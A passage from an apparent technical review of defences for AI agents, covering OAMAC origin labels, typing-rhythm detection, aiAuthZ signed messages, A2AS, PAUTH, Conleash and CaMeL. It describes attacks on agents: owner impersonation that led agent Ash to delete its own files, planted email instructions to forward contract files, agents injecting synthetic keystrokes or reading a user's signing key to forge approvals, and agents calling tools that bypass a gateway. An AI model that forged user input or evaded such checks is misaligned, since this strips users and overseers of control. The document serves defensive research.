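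The system instead checks whether a process (a running program) belongs to a terminal and which process started it. It uses this information to label the process by origin, such as "physical" for a program launched from a local terminal, "remote" for one launched over a network login, or "service" for a background program. Any program the process starts inherits its label, so an intruder can't lose the "remote" label by launching another program or gaining administrator rights.

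Mohammed and Orak tested this on one Linux virtual machine. When they logged in over the network with administrator rights and tried to open sensitive kernel settings, the kernel blocked every attempt. The same commands worked from a local terminal. The machine also restarted normally, though OAMAC's own loading program failed when they restarted it under rules that restricted services. They observed no slowdown but ran no benchmarks. They tested whether the rules worked as intended, but didn't test how well they hold up against someone trying to evade them.

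OAMAC targets network intruders, and its labels only partly fit agents. If a user starts a coding agent from a local terminal, the agent and everything it launches inherit the "physical" label, so the labels don't distinguish the agent from its user. They are more useful if the agent runs as a background service. Mohammed and Orak used the labels to keep remote and background programs from changing OAMAC's configuration, and a gateway's record of approvals could be protected the same way.

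But an agent that runs as a service and can also type into a local terminal window could get around this, because the commands it types there would run as "physical". Mohammed and Orak knowingly accept this kind of ambiguity. They treat the local session as the trust boundary and make no distinction between a keyboard and an accessibility interface within it. Witnessd puts the boundary at the device. Going by the two designs, they would treat some common cases as follows:

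| Case | Witnessd's dual-source check | OAMAC |
|---|---|---|
| The user types at an attached keyboard | Validated | Physical |
| An agent injects keystrokes into a local terminal window | Not validated | Physical |
| An agent running as a service executes a command directly | No keystroke to check | Service |
| The user types through a remote-desktop tool | Probably not validated | Physical |
| A USB device poses as a keyboard | Validated | Physical |

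Used together, OAMAC could restrict what a background agent does directly, and a dual-source check could catch the agent's synthetic keystrokes in local windows. Neither paper tests the combination, and both systems fail if the agent gains control of the kernel.

### What typing rhythm can reveal

Neither design detects a device that poses as a keyboard. Lotto and colleagues asked whether typing rhythm could reveal such a device, using only how long each key stays down and how long the typist waits before pressing the next one. The detector has to accept typing from new users without any earlier samples of their typing.

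Researchers made artificial copies of 18,816 recorded typing sessions, keeping the keys but replacing the timing. Some programs picked the timing at random, others took the preceding keystrokes into account, and the most complex used neural networks trained on human typing. The researchers then trained fairly simple classifiers to tell the copies from the originals.

The study's main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a random artificial session as more suspicious than a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With 70 keystrokes to analyze, detectors scored above 0.9 against every generator when they had been trained on that generator, but often scored much lower when they hadn't. A detector trained on a mixture of four generators scored above 0.9 against most of the generators tested, but only 0.887, 0.714 and 0.712 against the other three.

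The detector scored lowest against two quite simple generators. One of them just draws pairs of timings at random from recordings of real people. The detector's score against it was 0.714, which means that given a random human sample and a random generated one, it ranks them the wrong way round more than a quarter of the time. The neural networks were easier to detect. These results suggest that evading the detector may not take much sophistication.

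These scores aren't error rates for everyday use. Lotto and colleagues say their study can't estimate how often the detector would raise false alarms, because they worked only with recordings. They didn't play the artificial typing through a real USB device, and the recordings don't cover every keyboard or accessibility tool. Their training and test sets come from different sessions but may include the same people, which could make the results somewhat optimistic.

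For approvals, the amount of typing required is probably a bigger obstacle. Scores rose quickly between 10 and 70 keystrokes, and 70 keystrokes is about a sentence. Someone who approves an action with a click or a single key leaves no typing rhythm to analyse. The method seems better suited to checking a long typed instruction, or to raising an alert when a new "keyboard" starts typing commands.

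### When a person's own input is synthetic

Many people type through software. Dictation programs turn speech into text, and people who can't use a keyboard may work entirely through accessibility tools. Microsoft's *KEYBDINPUT structure (winuser.h)* says that the Windows injection interface supports methods other than the keyboard, such as handwriting. If only physical keystrokes counted, people who rely on these methods could never approve anything.

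Remote desktops cause a similar problem. The person presses a real key on another computer, but the host receives the keystroke from a program. A dual-source check on the host would probably reject it. OAMAC would accept the keystroke because programs that someone operates through a remote-desktop tool run in a local session. However, OAMAC would also accept input from a stranger who had taken over that tool. Mohammed and Orak acknowledge that remote graphical sessions may need finer labels.

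Operating systems can make exceptions for accessibility software, as Windows does with UIAccess, but agents often need the same permissions. In *Does using HIDVirtualDevice rule out Mac App Store distribution?*, a developer reports that macOS asks the user for accessibility permission when an application with the virtual-device entitlement runs. A user who wants an agent to operate the computer has good reason to agree, and doing so may give the agent what it needs to imitate the user.

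Android marks accessibility events and lets each application decide how to handle them, which is more flexible. But the mark doesn't distinguish a disabled user's usual tool from an agent with the same permission. The operating system could let users name one tool as their input method and refuse approvals from all other tools. Users would then have to trust that tool as much as a keyboard. Approval could also move to a separate device, such as a phone with a passkey, if the person can use one.

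### The privacy cost of watching the keyboard

A program that compares two streams of keystrokes has to read both, including passwords and private messages. A keylogger does the same, and anyone who compromised the program could use it as one.

Condrey tries to limit what his system keeps, as do Lotto and colleagues. Witnessd stores hashes of the document and the number and timing of keystrokes, but not which keys the user pressed. It does record how the typing moves between eight keyboard zones of three to six keys each. Condrey regards this as protecting the content, but it may protect less than he hopes, because predictive text on older mobile phones could identify whole words from eight keys with three or four letters each.

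The rhythm detector receives only keystroke timings. In the intended design, the computer calculates these locally and immediately discards the record of which keys were pressed. But researchers have long used typing rhythm to identify people, so a record of timings alone is still personal data of a sort.

Checking an approval requires much less data than either system collects. A gateway could run its check only while an approval request is on the screen, and keep only the result. That would be enough for a dual-source check on one keystroke, but not for a detector that needs a long sample of typing.

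### A real keystroke and an unread request

As with Not-a-Bot, even if these methods let the host establish that a person pressed a key on a physical keyboard, the user may still have been writing something else, such as a letter, when the approval window appeared.

Condrey acknowledges that someone who types out a text written by a language model gets valid evidence from Witnessd, because the system can establish that typing took place but not where the ideas came from. He sees some protection in the effort of typing the whole document. Single-key approval lacks that protection, because pressing Enter takes the same effort whether or not the user has read what they are approving.

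A system-owned button reduces the problem because pressing it has a fixed meaning. At the device level, a keystroke is only a key and a time, so a gateway would have to connect the keystroke to a particular request before treating it as permission to forward the files.

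## Signed user messages checked outside the agent: aiAuthZ

It's possible to know that a person pressed a key without knowing who it was. This matters most when an agent takes messages from several people, such as on a shared chat server, where a stranger's request arrives by the same route as the owner's.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents in this position. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging services, stored memory and tools. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own virtual machine, command-line access, email and access to a Discord chat server. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. The study documents eleven cases but no failure rates, because the researchers were looking for single examples of what can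 go wrong.

In one case, an agent called Ash refused a researcher's requests for information about other users and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. When the researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again, Ash still refused because the account's user ID, which stays the same when the name changes, did not match Chris's. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation from there and accepted the researcher as its owner. It then deleted the files containing its memory and configuration, and the researcher was able to reassign administrative access. Several people had tried to impersonate the owner before this attempt worked.

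In another case, a researcher posing as Andy, the owner of two agents named Doug and Mira, emailed them to warn that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they then sought confirmation through Andy's Discord account. An impostor who controlled that account would have given the same reassuring answer.

OpenClaw's system prompt names the owner, but Shapira and colleagues note that the model has nothing to verify this against. They suggest adding the owner's permanent user ID to the agent's instructions. That would probably have helped Ash, but only on Discord, and only if the model compared the IDs.

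### What the user signs

*aiAuthZ*, a July 2026 preprint by Sai Varun Kodathala, moves the comparison out of the model. Its gateway runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. Each user receives a secret key at enrolment and has one of four roles: owner, member, guest or system. The gateway keeps a copy of every key.

When a user sends a message m, software on the user's side computes the tag

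t = HMAC-SHA256(k, J(u, s, H(m), n, τ))

HMAC is a standard way to build a message authentication code from a hash function. Here k is the user's key, u identifies the user, s identifies the session (one conversation), H(m) is a hash of the message text, n is a nonce and τ is the time. J encodes the five fields in a fixed order without spaces, so both sides compute the tag over identical bytes.

The gateway checks that the timestamp falls within a window (300 seconds by default), that the tag it computes matches the one it received, and that the nonce is new.

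Suppose the owner writes "Summarise the latest email from the supplier" at 14:00:00, and somebody who has captured the message sends it again later. The gateway would respond like this:

| What arrives | Time | Tag | Nonce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, at 14:00:01 | In window | Matches | New | Accepted |
| An exact copy, at 14:02:00 | In window | Matches | Already used | Rejected |
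| A copy with a new nonce, at 14:02:00 | In window | Doesn't match | Not checked | Rejected |
| An exact copy, at 14:10:00 | Too old | Not checked | Not checked | Rejected |

Only the nonce check catches the exact copy at 14:02, so the gateway has to store each nonce for at least as long as the window lasts. If several gateway processes run at once, they also have to share one list of used nonces, or a process that did not receive the original will accept the copy.

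The accepted message binds the session to the owner. The gateway then rejects messages from any other user in that session, even if they are properly signed. The accepted message also becomes the session's active message, and the agent's host must include its identifier in every tool call. The identifier expires, so the agent can act only for a limited time after a verified message. A job that runs overnight would presumably need another message or an identity with the "system" role.

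In Ash's case, the new private channel would not have helped the researcher. The gateway identifies the sender only by the key that produced the tag, not by display name, so the researcher's messages would have carried the researcher's own role in every channel. Someone who had stolen Andy's Discord account would also have needed Andy's key to sign messages as Andy.

### How the gateway decides on a tool call

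For each tool call, the gateway looks up the user behind the session and applies three kinds of rule in order. The first determines whether the user's role may use the tool. By default, non-owners have no access to the command line, files, email or environment settings. The second restricts the details of the call, such as the paths it may read, the web addresses it may contact, the recipients of a message and the amount of data it may write. The third limits how often users may call the tool.

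The rules are in a database on the gateway's machine, where the agent can't read or rewrite them. The agent could still learn some of them by trial and error, because the gateway returns a reason with each refusal, such as the path it denied. This seems acceptable because the reasons make refusals understandable, as long as the rules don't depend on secrecy.

The gateway then records the decision in an audit chain. If rᵢ is the record of decision number i, its hash is

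hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, J(rᵢ))

Each hash depends on the one before, so editing or deleting an old record breaks the chain from that point on. Someone with full control of the database could still recompute the whole chain. To detect this, the operator has to store the latest hash elsewhere from time to time. The records contain digests of the messages, not their text, so the operator can erase old messages for privacy without breaking the chain.

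These protections apply only to calls that reach the gateway. In tests with two agent runtimes, Kodathala left their built-in command-line, file and web tools switched on, and the model used those tools without ever calling the gateway. This is a failure of complete mediation, and *aiAuthZ* offers three remedies. A program can scan the runtime's configuration for overlapping tools. The operator can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Or the gateway can hold the passwords and access keys for outside services and add them to a call only after allowing it. Kodathala considers the last remedy the strongest because a tool that bypasses the gateway then has no credentials, but it wouldn't protect unencrypted files on the agent's machine.

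### Where the user's key is kept

The user's tag is evidence that the user sent a message only if the agent can't produce the tag itself. Kodathala assumes that users receive their keys through a separate channel and keep them secret. A small library signs messages on the client, and the architecture diagram shows an agent host with no keys. But *aiAuthZ* doesn't specify which device holds the user's copy of the key.

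If the key is on the user's phone and the agent runs on a server, the agent has no obvious way to sign messages as the user. But many people run an agent on the same laptop they use to talk to it. A coding agent with command-line access under the user's account may be able to read the key file. It could then write a message in the user's name with a matching tag, a new nonce and the correct time. The gateway would accept that message even if the gateway ran on another machine.

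Hardware that doesn't release the key would stop the agent from copying it, but might not stop the agent from using it. If the chat program signs whatever appears in its text box, an agent that can operate the screen can get a message signed by typing it there. The signing program would have to establish that a person wrote or confirmed the message, which is the problem of synthetic input again. A separate device avoids most of this problem but adds some inconvenience to every message.

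Ordinary chat applications such as Discord's don't compute these tags, so the user needs either a special client or a relay that signs on their behalf. If the relay identifies people by their Discord accounts, anyone who controls an account can also sign as its user, and Doug and Mira's owner would be no better protected than before.

### What the tests establish

In Kodathala's largest test, 15 language models faced eight attack scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*. Each model ran each scenario five times, with a different amount of randomness in its output each time, and failed the scenario if it attempted the dangerous call even once. Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused three, the lowest number among models that completed the set. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, refused four. The gateway blocked every attempted call.

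The last result is weaker than it sounds, because Kodathala fixed the caller as a non-owner in advance and the rules denied non-owners the tools that the attacks needed. Kodathala acknowledges that the blocks were therefore unsurprising, and they would have happened without signatures. The result does show that the gateway's decision doesn't vary with the model. When Kodathala buried a malicious instruction in logs of up to about 48,000 tokens, some models that had refused a short version complied with a longer one, but the gateway blocked all 12 attempts.

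A smaller comparison isolates the effect of checking the user's identity, using nine cases from *Agents of Chaos* that permissions or usage limits could address. The full design blocked all nine. A version that checked the details of each call but not the user's identity blocked four. In the other five, the attacker used something the owner also needs, such as the command line, so rules that don't distinguish between users must allow both people or block both. A third version, which passed along delegated permissions without checking the details of calls, blocked none.

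This is the best evidence in the paper for signing each message, but it only compares rule sets on a few reconstructed cases. The two weaker versions are Kodathala's simplified imitations of other published designs. They provide little evidence of how those systems would perform, particularly since the delegation protocol is meant to work alongside separate rules.

The closest test to a full trial used a gateway on its own virtual machine and a real installation of OpenClaw. The gateway verified a message signed by a non-owner, bound the session, and then refused a command-line call because of the user's role. Kodathala did not run a complete destructive attack because it could have caused real damage. All 58 of the software's automated tests passed, including tests of signatures, nonces and session binding. No reported experiment let the agent try to obtain the user's key.

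The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to make a decision, while a call to the model took at least a second. The 0.03 milliseconds is for a local decision and seems to exclude network travel time to the gateway's machine. Kodathala compares it with 53 milliseconds for a rival system that consults a cloud registry, but the two figures probably aren't directly comparable.

### Proving authorship to someone else

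If an employee denies having sent a message that led to a large payment, the company can show that the message's tag matches the employee's key. But the gateway also holds that key and could have made the tag itself, so an outside arbitrator has to trust the company. The audit chain doesn't settle the dispute, because it shows that the records haven't changed since the gateway wrote them, and the gateway could have written false ones. Kodathala accepts this limit in exchange for a fast and simple scheme, and recommends public-key signatures where this limit matters. Those signatures would also stop someone who broke into the gateway from signing messages as its users.

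For each accepted message, the gateway also issues a receipt as a QR code, which people can forward or screenshot and check later. Kodathala tested 25 receipts under eight conditions, including compression, resizing and cropping, and on average 94% still verified. The rate for untouched images was slightly lower, at 92%. The system accepted none of 25 forgeries made with the wrong key. *aiAuthZ* describes the receipt as proof that a specific person authorised a specific action, which seems to overstate what it shows. The code in the receipt covers the user, the message identifier and a hash of the message, but not the tool call. The receipt is therefore evidence of what the user wrote, to the extent that one trusts the gateway, but the agent may have done something else.

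### An authentic message and a harmful action

The same gap appears while the agent is working. The owner's request to summarise the supplier's email has passed every check, and the session is bound to the owner. The agent opens the email, reads the planted instruction and proposes to forward the contract files, quoting the identifier of the owner's message. That message is still active and owners may send email, so the gateway allows the call unless a rule excludes the outside address.

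As with a login, the gateway identifies the user but doesn't compare the proposed action with what the user asked for. Kodathala says that binding the session to a user is decisive when the attacker is someone else, but does nothing by itself against an injection that acts with the user's own authority. This is a serious limitation, since a person with a private assistant is most likely to face the second kind of attack.

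Kodathala tested the gateway on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data agents read. The test used two models, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and allowed payments only to known payees. The gateway blocked all seven calls that the models directed towards the attacker because of this list of payees, and any other system with the same list would have blocked them too. Neither model completed an attack even without the gateway, so there was little to improve. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks that the models completed fell from 100% to 80%.

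Tighter rules on recipients would stop the contract files from leaving, but they would also stop the owner from writing to a new supplier until somebody updated the list. The owner could instead approve the one exact action, as in the phone-based designs discussed later. An aiAuthZ tag can't serve as such an approval, because the user signs the text of a message before the agent has chosen any action.

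### Marks in the text the model reads

Kodathala keeps the evidence of identity inaccessible to the model. Another approach is to mark each piece of text in the conversation history so that the model can tell where it came from. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) combines such marks with a check performed by code, and the two offer quite different protection.

A2AS is a proposed security layer for agents. Its "authenticated prompts" carry a hash computed from information such as the text's origin, content and metadata. A program can check the hash before the model runs and reject text whose hash is wrong. The model never sees the rejected text, so nothing in it can affect the decision. How much the check proves depends on whether the hash uses a secret key, because anybody can compute a plain hash. The paper leaves this unclear. Neelou and colleagues compare the scheme to signing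 requests with HMAC, which uses a secret key, but their description of the hash doesn't mention one.

Even with a key, the check would let the supplier's email through, because nobody has altered the text since the mail tool returned it. How the model treats the email then depends on the rest of the mark. A2AS encloses each input in tags that show whether it came from the user or a tool, and adds a warning to treat external content as untrusted and, by default, not to follow instructions from tools. No program enforces the tags or the warning, so they have the same weakness as any other markers in the conversation history.

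The warning in the paper's example is also a little confusing, because it labels text in both the user's and the tool's tags as untrusted external content. The user's request to review some emails is in one of these tags, yet the model is evidently supposed to carry it out. The tag shows where the request came from but gives it no authority.

Neelou and colleagues write that their in-context defences significantly reduce the success of attacks, but they report no experiment. The paper's sample conversation, in which the model spots a planted instruction and leaves it out of its report, is an illustration. They do acknowledge that models may interpret the warnings differently and that small models may not reason well enough to follow them. A2AS also includes "behavior certificates", which limit the tools and files an agent may use and which code enforces when the agent acts. If the certificate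 for an email summariser doesn't include sending, the forwarding fails whatever the model makes of the tags. (The work on provenance gates, which a later section covers, includes a test of an in-context warning.)

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a similar mark in use at a healthcare technology company with nine OpenClaw agents. The framework adds a "trusted metadata envelope" to each incoming message, containing the sender's identity, the channel, the time and routing information. The sender doesn't write the envelope, and the model has instructions to trust nothing else about who sent the message. Other text, such as display names, forwarded messages and tool results, is labelled untrusted.

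This should make a trick like the changed display name harder, because the model receives the sender's identity afresh in every channel. Maiti calls the envelope "cryptographically structured", but the protection described still depends on the model following instructions. A sender could include text that looks like an envelope, so the model is also told to ignore anything resembling metadata in a user's message. Maiti calls this the most brittle of the architecture's four layers. The other three isolate the agent's programs, keep passwords away from it and restrict which outside addresses it can contact, and none of them depends on the model following instructions.

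The evidence for the envelope is thin. Maiti reports that labelling untrusted content reduced compliance with injected instructions in the company's testing, but gives no figures. The four serious findings from the company's audit concerned exposed passwords and file permissions. Maiti also lists the envelope as the defence against the impersonation of Ash's owner, but bases this on the design rather than on an attempt to repeat the attack. In a comparison of the company's successive set-ups, only the one the company was still moving to has the full system of envelopes and labels.

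A small change would turn this envelope into an enforced check. The framework already has the sender's identity when it writes the envelope, so it could also send it to a gateway, which would decide what tools the agent may use for that sender. The identity would be no more reliable than the chat account it came from, but nothing written in a message could change the sender's permissions.

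## Permissions derived from the user's request: PAUTH and Conleash

aiAuthZ checks who wrote a request but not what it asks for. A gateway could also use the request itself as a limit. If it works out what a summary requires before the agent opens the supplier's email, the planted instruction can't affect the result, and the result won't include forwarding files.

According to *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, this works only if the permission is no wider than the trusted request and the gateway has correct information about what each tool can do. PAUTH derives the permission from the user's words, while Conleash derives it from choices the user makes as the agent works. By then the agent may have read something hostile, but the choice still comes directly from the user.

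### Paying an invoice with PAUTH

Many web services let outside programs act for a user through OAuth, a standard in which the user grants a program a named permission, such as "transfer money". Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond OAuth* that such a permission covers the type of action but not its details, so a user who wants to send $100 to Bob has to let the agent send any amount to anyone. A newer extension to OAuth allows permissions with exact values, but then the user has to approve each call. It also can't express "a quarter of my Citi balance" until somebody has looked up the balance.

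Under PAUTH (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization), the user approves a task once, and each server involved independently determines which calls the task should produce. An example of such a task is "If Northgate's invoice 4471 is under $2,000, pay it from my bank account."

1. The user checks the text and signs it, so the agent can't alter it. The relevant account numbers are attached.
2. A proxy beside the agent sends the signed text to Northgate's billing server and to the bank, with descriptions of the tools that both offer.
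3. On each server, a language model translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model has no access to emails or web pages, so text planted there can't reach it. If three attempts produce no valid program, the server authorises nothing.
4. Ordinary code reduces the program to a slice, which describes a call that this server should expect and the values and conditions it depends on. The program itself never runs. The bank's slice would look roughly like this:

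```
let due = Northgate.getAmountDue("4471")
assert due < 2000
Bank.transfer(MY_ACCOUNT, NORTHGATE_ACCOUNT, due)
```

5. The agent asks the billing server for the amount due. The server returns 1,850 in an envelope, a signed record that ties the value to the call that produced it: ⟨1850, Northgate.getAmountDue("4471")⟩.
6. The agent asks the bank to transfer $1,850, and the proxy attaches the envelope. The bank verifies the billing server's signature, puts 1,850 into its slice, checks the condition and compares the result with the call.

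The bank would respond to different calls as follows:

| What the agent requests | What the bank finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $1,850 to Northgate, with the envelope | Everything matches | Pays |
| $1,950 to Northgate, with the envelope | Wrong amount | Asks the user |
| $1,850 to another account, with the envelope | Wrong recipient | Asks the user |
| $2,300 to Northgate, with an envelope for $2,300 | Over the limit | Asks the user |
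| $1,850 to Northgate, with a forged envelope | Invalid signature | Drops the call |

The bank's question includes the details, for example whether to transfer $1,950 to Northgate. The agent must not be able to answer it, and PAUTH doesn't provide a channel that prevents this. Sharma and colleagues assume that the user interface is authentic, that the server's model translates the task correctly, that each server reports its own data truthfully, and that the user reads every task carefully before signing. The last assumption is easier to accept for one task than for dozens of prompts.

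PAUTH treats the agent and the proxy as untrusted, but the proxy passes the servers' public keys between them. The paper doesn't describe an independent check of these keys, and without one a bank couldn't be sure whose signature it was verifying. The matching procedure doesn't seem to record completed payments, so a second identical transfer might match too. PAUTH also reduces privacy, because the bank and the billing server both read the whole task.

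### What the PAUTH tests found

Sharma and colleagues tested PAUTH on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo. They also made 634 adversarial calls, which changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. They got the same results when they ran all the tests inside AgentDojo and on OpenClaw, where separate servers exchanged envelopes over a network.

PAUTH stopped all 634 adversarial calls and referred them to the user. Of the 100 tasks, 71 ran without interruption as originally worded. The other 29 left out a detail or referred the agent to a file or web page. When a model would have to read a value from such a source, PAUTH uses a placeholder that matches nothing, so the server asks the user. After the researchers rewrote the tasks to include the missing details, all 100 ran without interruption.

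The baseline was an OAuth-style permission, which let through every adversarial call that used a permitted tool with altered details. This confirms the researchers' criticism of OAuth, but the result was almost inevitable, and they didn't test any rival defence on the same calls. 71 is probably a better guide to ordinary use than 100, because the researchers knew what PAUTH needed when they rewrote the tasks.

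Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model and the type of task. Each server incurs this cost once per task. Translation spares the user many approvals, because 44 of the tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five.

The researchers tested four models, three of them on only some of the tasks, and all four translated their tasks correctly. The researchers argue that a mistake would usually cause an unnecessary question, because a wrong rule would let an attack through only if it matched the attacker's call. This is convincing for a wrong account number but not for a missing condition. If the model left out the $2,000 limit, the bank would pay a $5,000 invoice without asking.

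### Conleash: choosing which files and for whom

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which leaves permissions to the host. Hosts often offer "Allow once" or "Always allow" for a whole tool. A user who picks "Always allow" to let the agent email one brochure also lets it email any file to anyone. Li, Khabra and colleagues built Conleash to offer narrower choices (*Options, Not Clicks*, 2026).

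Suppose the agent tries to send Northgate a copy of the invoice. Conleash intercepts the call and lets the user choose which files the agent may attach and for whom. The user could allow only this file, or anything in the invoices folder, to go to Northgate's address. If the user picks the folder, the agent can send Northgate the next invoice without a prompt. If a planted instruction then leads the agent to try to send the contract files to a stranger, Conleash prompts the user again, because both the files and the recipient are outside what the user allowed.

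To compare calls, Conleash describes each one by four labels:

φ = ⟨lᵢ, lₒ, τ, E⟩

Here lᵢ is where the data comes from, lₒ is where it goes, τ is whether it is sensitive and E is the set of effects, such as reading, writing or deleting. An earlier permission φ′ covers the call if

lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′, lₒ ⊑ lₒ′, τ ⊑ τ′ and E ⊑ E′

where ⊑ means "is no broader than". A single file is no broader than its folder, for instance. All four conditions have to hold, so permission to read a folder doesn't cover deleting it. These labels can't distinguish one project folder from another, so Conleash can also store the particular folder or address that the user chose.

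Users can add fixed rules that no later approval can override, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". Conleash tracks sensitive data from step to step, so such a rule still applies after the agent compresses a file.

Ordinary logic makes the final comparison, but a language model assigns the labels from the tool's description and the details of the call. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model's mistakes can cause missed or unnecessary prompts. The untrusted agent writes the call details that the model reads, and the reported tests don't include text meant to mislead the model.

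Even correct labels leave some room for an attacker. If the user has allowed any invoice to go to Northgate, a planted instruction could make the agent send the wrong one. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* notes that detecting changes within an allowed action requires information about where the action's details came from.

### How well Conleash drew the line

The main test used 984 sequences of tool calls, with 3,538 steps in total. Conleash made the right decision at 98.2% of the steps. It caught every call that went beyond an earlier permission, but missed 15 of the 356 steps that broke a fixed rule, often because its rule language couldn't express the relevant distinction. Errors add up over a long task, and Conleash got every step right in only 82.6% of the sequences that involved several servers.

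A language model generated these sequences, and the researchers derived the correct answers by simulating Conleash's own procedure. The test therefore mostly measures whether the software follows its design, and it can't show whether the scopes match what users would want.

The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. By Conleash's definition, 291 of the 1,435 calls crossed a boundary, and Conleash caught 278 of them. "Always allow" caught none. Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model judges whether a call is risky, caught six, though the researchers note that it has a different purpose. A boundary crossing isn't necessarily harmful, so the 278 calls Conleash caught weren't necessarily mistakes. If each catch produced a prompt, developers would see five or six per session on average, which seems tolerable.

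The delay may be a bigger problem. The logical check takes 8.2 milliseconds, but assigning the labels takes 4.69 seconds per call. The real sessions averaged about 29 calls, so labelling would add more than two minutes to an average session. The researchers expect caching to remove most of this delay but report no measurements with caching.

Sixteen people also tested Conleash, each completing three tasks with it and three with an ordinary prompt. Before the study, only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always allow" just to get rid of them. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary prompt, but each lasting permission in Conleash had a limited scope. Conleash let 41.9% of calls through under permissions already given. Fifteen participants preferred it, and they were more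 confident that they knew what they had allowed.

Participants then wrote their own fixed rules, and Conleash enforced 45 of the 48 correctly. The three failures came from vague rules such as "don't touch my photos". These results are encouraging for one supervised hour. But the study's behavioural results only cover which button people chose, so they don't show whether people would refuse a harmful request after months of prompts.

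### CaMeL: running a program written from the request

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, treats the user's query as the trusted source of the program to run. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a planning model reads only the query and writes a program in restricted Python, which an interpreter runs, calling the tools. For the invoice, the program might fetch the document, have a separate model extract the amount, and pay Northgate. That separate model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a step. It can still change the amount, so CaMeL attaches provenance labels to values and checks them before each tool call. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a recipient's address taken from an email stays marked as untrusted. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out, untrusted data can also determine which branch runs, but only among branches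 the planner has already written. CaMeL relies on the system that runs the agent to enforce the plan, whereas PAUTH lets the agent act freely and has each server check the calls it receives.

### "Deal with whatever the supplier needs"

All three designs depend on the user having expressed a limit somewhere, but many requests don't contain one. "Handle my travel", an example from *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), doesn't specify a maximum price or whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket.

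*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts user requests by how much they specify. Some state the action and all its details, some state the action but leave details to be read from content, and some name no action and defer to the content. Across the ten defences tested, attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action. The paper also notes that people typically leave details to the agent, so the requests that are easiest to protect may not be the most common.

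PAUTH handles a vague request by asking the user about the calls it can't derive. This is safe if the server's model detects the vagueness, but the model may instead turn loose wording into a precise rule. In one test task, the user asks the agent to "refund that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The resulting slice looks for a recent incoming payment of 10.00 and sends the money back to whoever made it, without checking that the sender is a friend. A mistaken refund of 10.00 would do little harm, but the researchers had inspected this slice and judged it faithful to the task.

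CaMeL's planner has a similar difficulty, since it has to write a program before anyone has read what the supplier wants. Conleash handles this better because it doesn't need to interpret the request. The agent proposes an action, and the user decides how far to allow it, but the supplier's email may already have influenced the proposal.

A program can't always derive a narrow permission from the user's request and earlier approvals. *Pincer* (2026) gives the example "Summarize my tax documents". If the user has already given the agent broad access to files, neither the request nor the earlier approvals show where the tax documents are. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an access control system in which a model drafts the permissions from a request or a plain-language description, and the user can correct the draft. The system also has a "YOLO" mode that grants the inferred permissions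 automatically, which Sharma and Grossman say is not secure.

The agent could ask what the user means. Wang and colleagues cite work in which such questions raised task success by up to 74%. However, Ma and colleagues cite another study in which an agent seeking clarification became much more susceptible to prompt injection. Asking before the agent reads anything untrusted would be safer, but the agent may not yet know what to ask.

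### "Follow the instructions in the document"

A user's request can be clear but leave the decision to someone else. For example, "read the file and follow its instructions" permits the agent to obey whatever an attacker has put in the file. Wang and colleagues call this mis-authorisation. Training the model to ignore instructions in data doesn't help much, because the user has told it to follow them. In tests reported by *Semantic Overlays* (2026), a model with such a defence still carried out a document's steps when explicitly told to, and it did so with the authority of whoever told it to follow the document.

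CaMeL can't plan such a task without giving up its main protection. As *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains, the planner would have to read the untrusted document to find out which steps to include. Conleash can let the agent follow the document within the scopes the user has allowed and ask about anything beyond them. This limits the damage, but harmful steps inside a scope will still run.

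If the request lacks details, PAUTH stops and prompts the user, or lets the agent look them up first. Suppose the amount and account number for Northgate's invoice appear only in a PDF attached to an email. The agent can read them and rewrite the task as "Pay $1,850 to account 7730", with the new values highlighted, for the user to check and sign. The servers will enforce the signed version exactly, even if a fraudster sent the email and owns account 7730. Here PAUTH depends on an approval prompt, and the user has to know or look up Northgate's real account number.

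A stricter system can refuse such payments. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a task in which the user asks the agent to send $100 to a shop whose account number appears only on an untrusted page. The protected agent fails by design because it has no trusted source to check the number against. The unprotected agent completes the payment. Refusing is safe, but many people want an agent so that they don't have to copy account numbers from invoices.

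*ROPE* (2026) treats each detail separately. A model marks whether the user wrote the value, whether it should come from the user's own records, or whether the request leaves it to a named source or other content. Northgate's account number could then come from a past payment while the amount comes from the invoice. When the user leaves a value to other content, the system can't check the value's origin for that task.

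### A task whose needs change midway

Even a precise request may not cover every action that turns out to be necessary. Northgate might reply that invoice 4480 has replaced 4471 and includes a late fee, or its payment page might require the agent to log in first. The agent then needs to do something the user never mentioned, and it has learned this from untrusted text.

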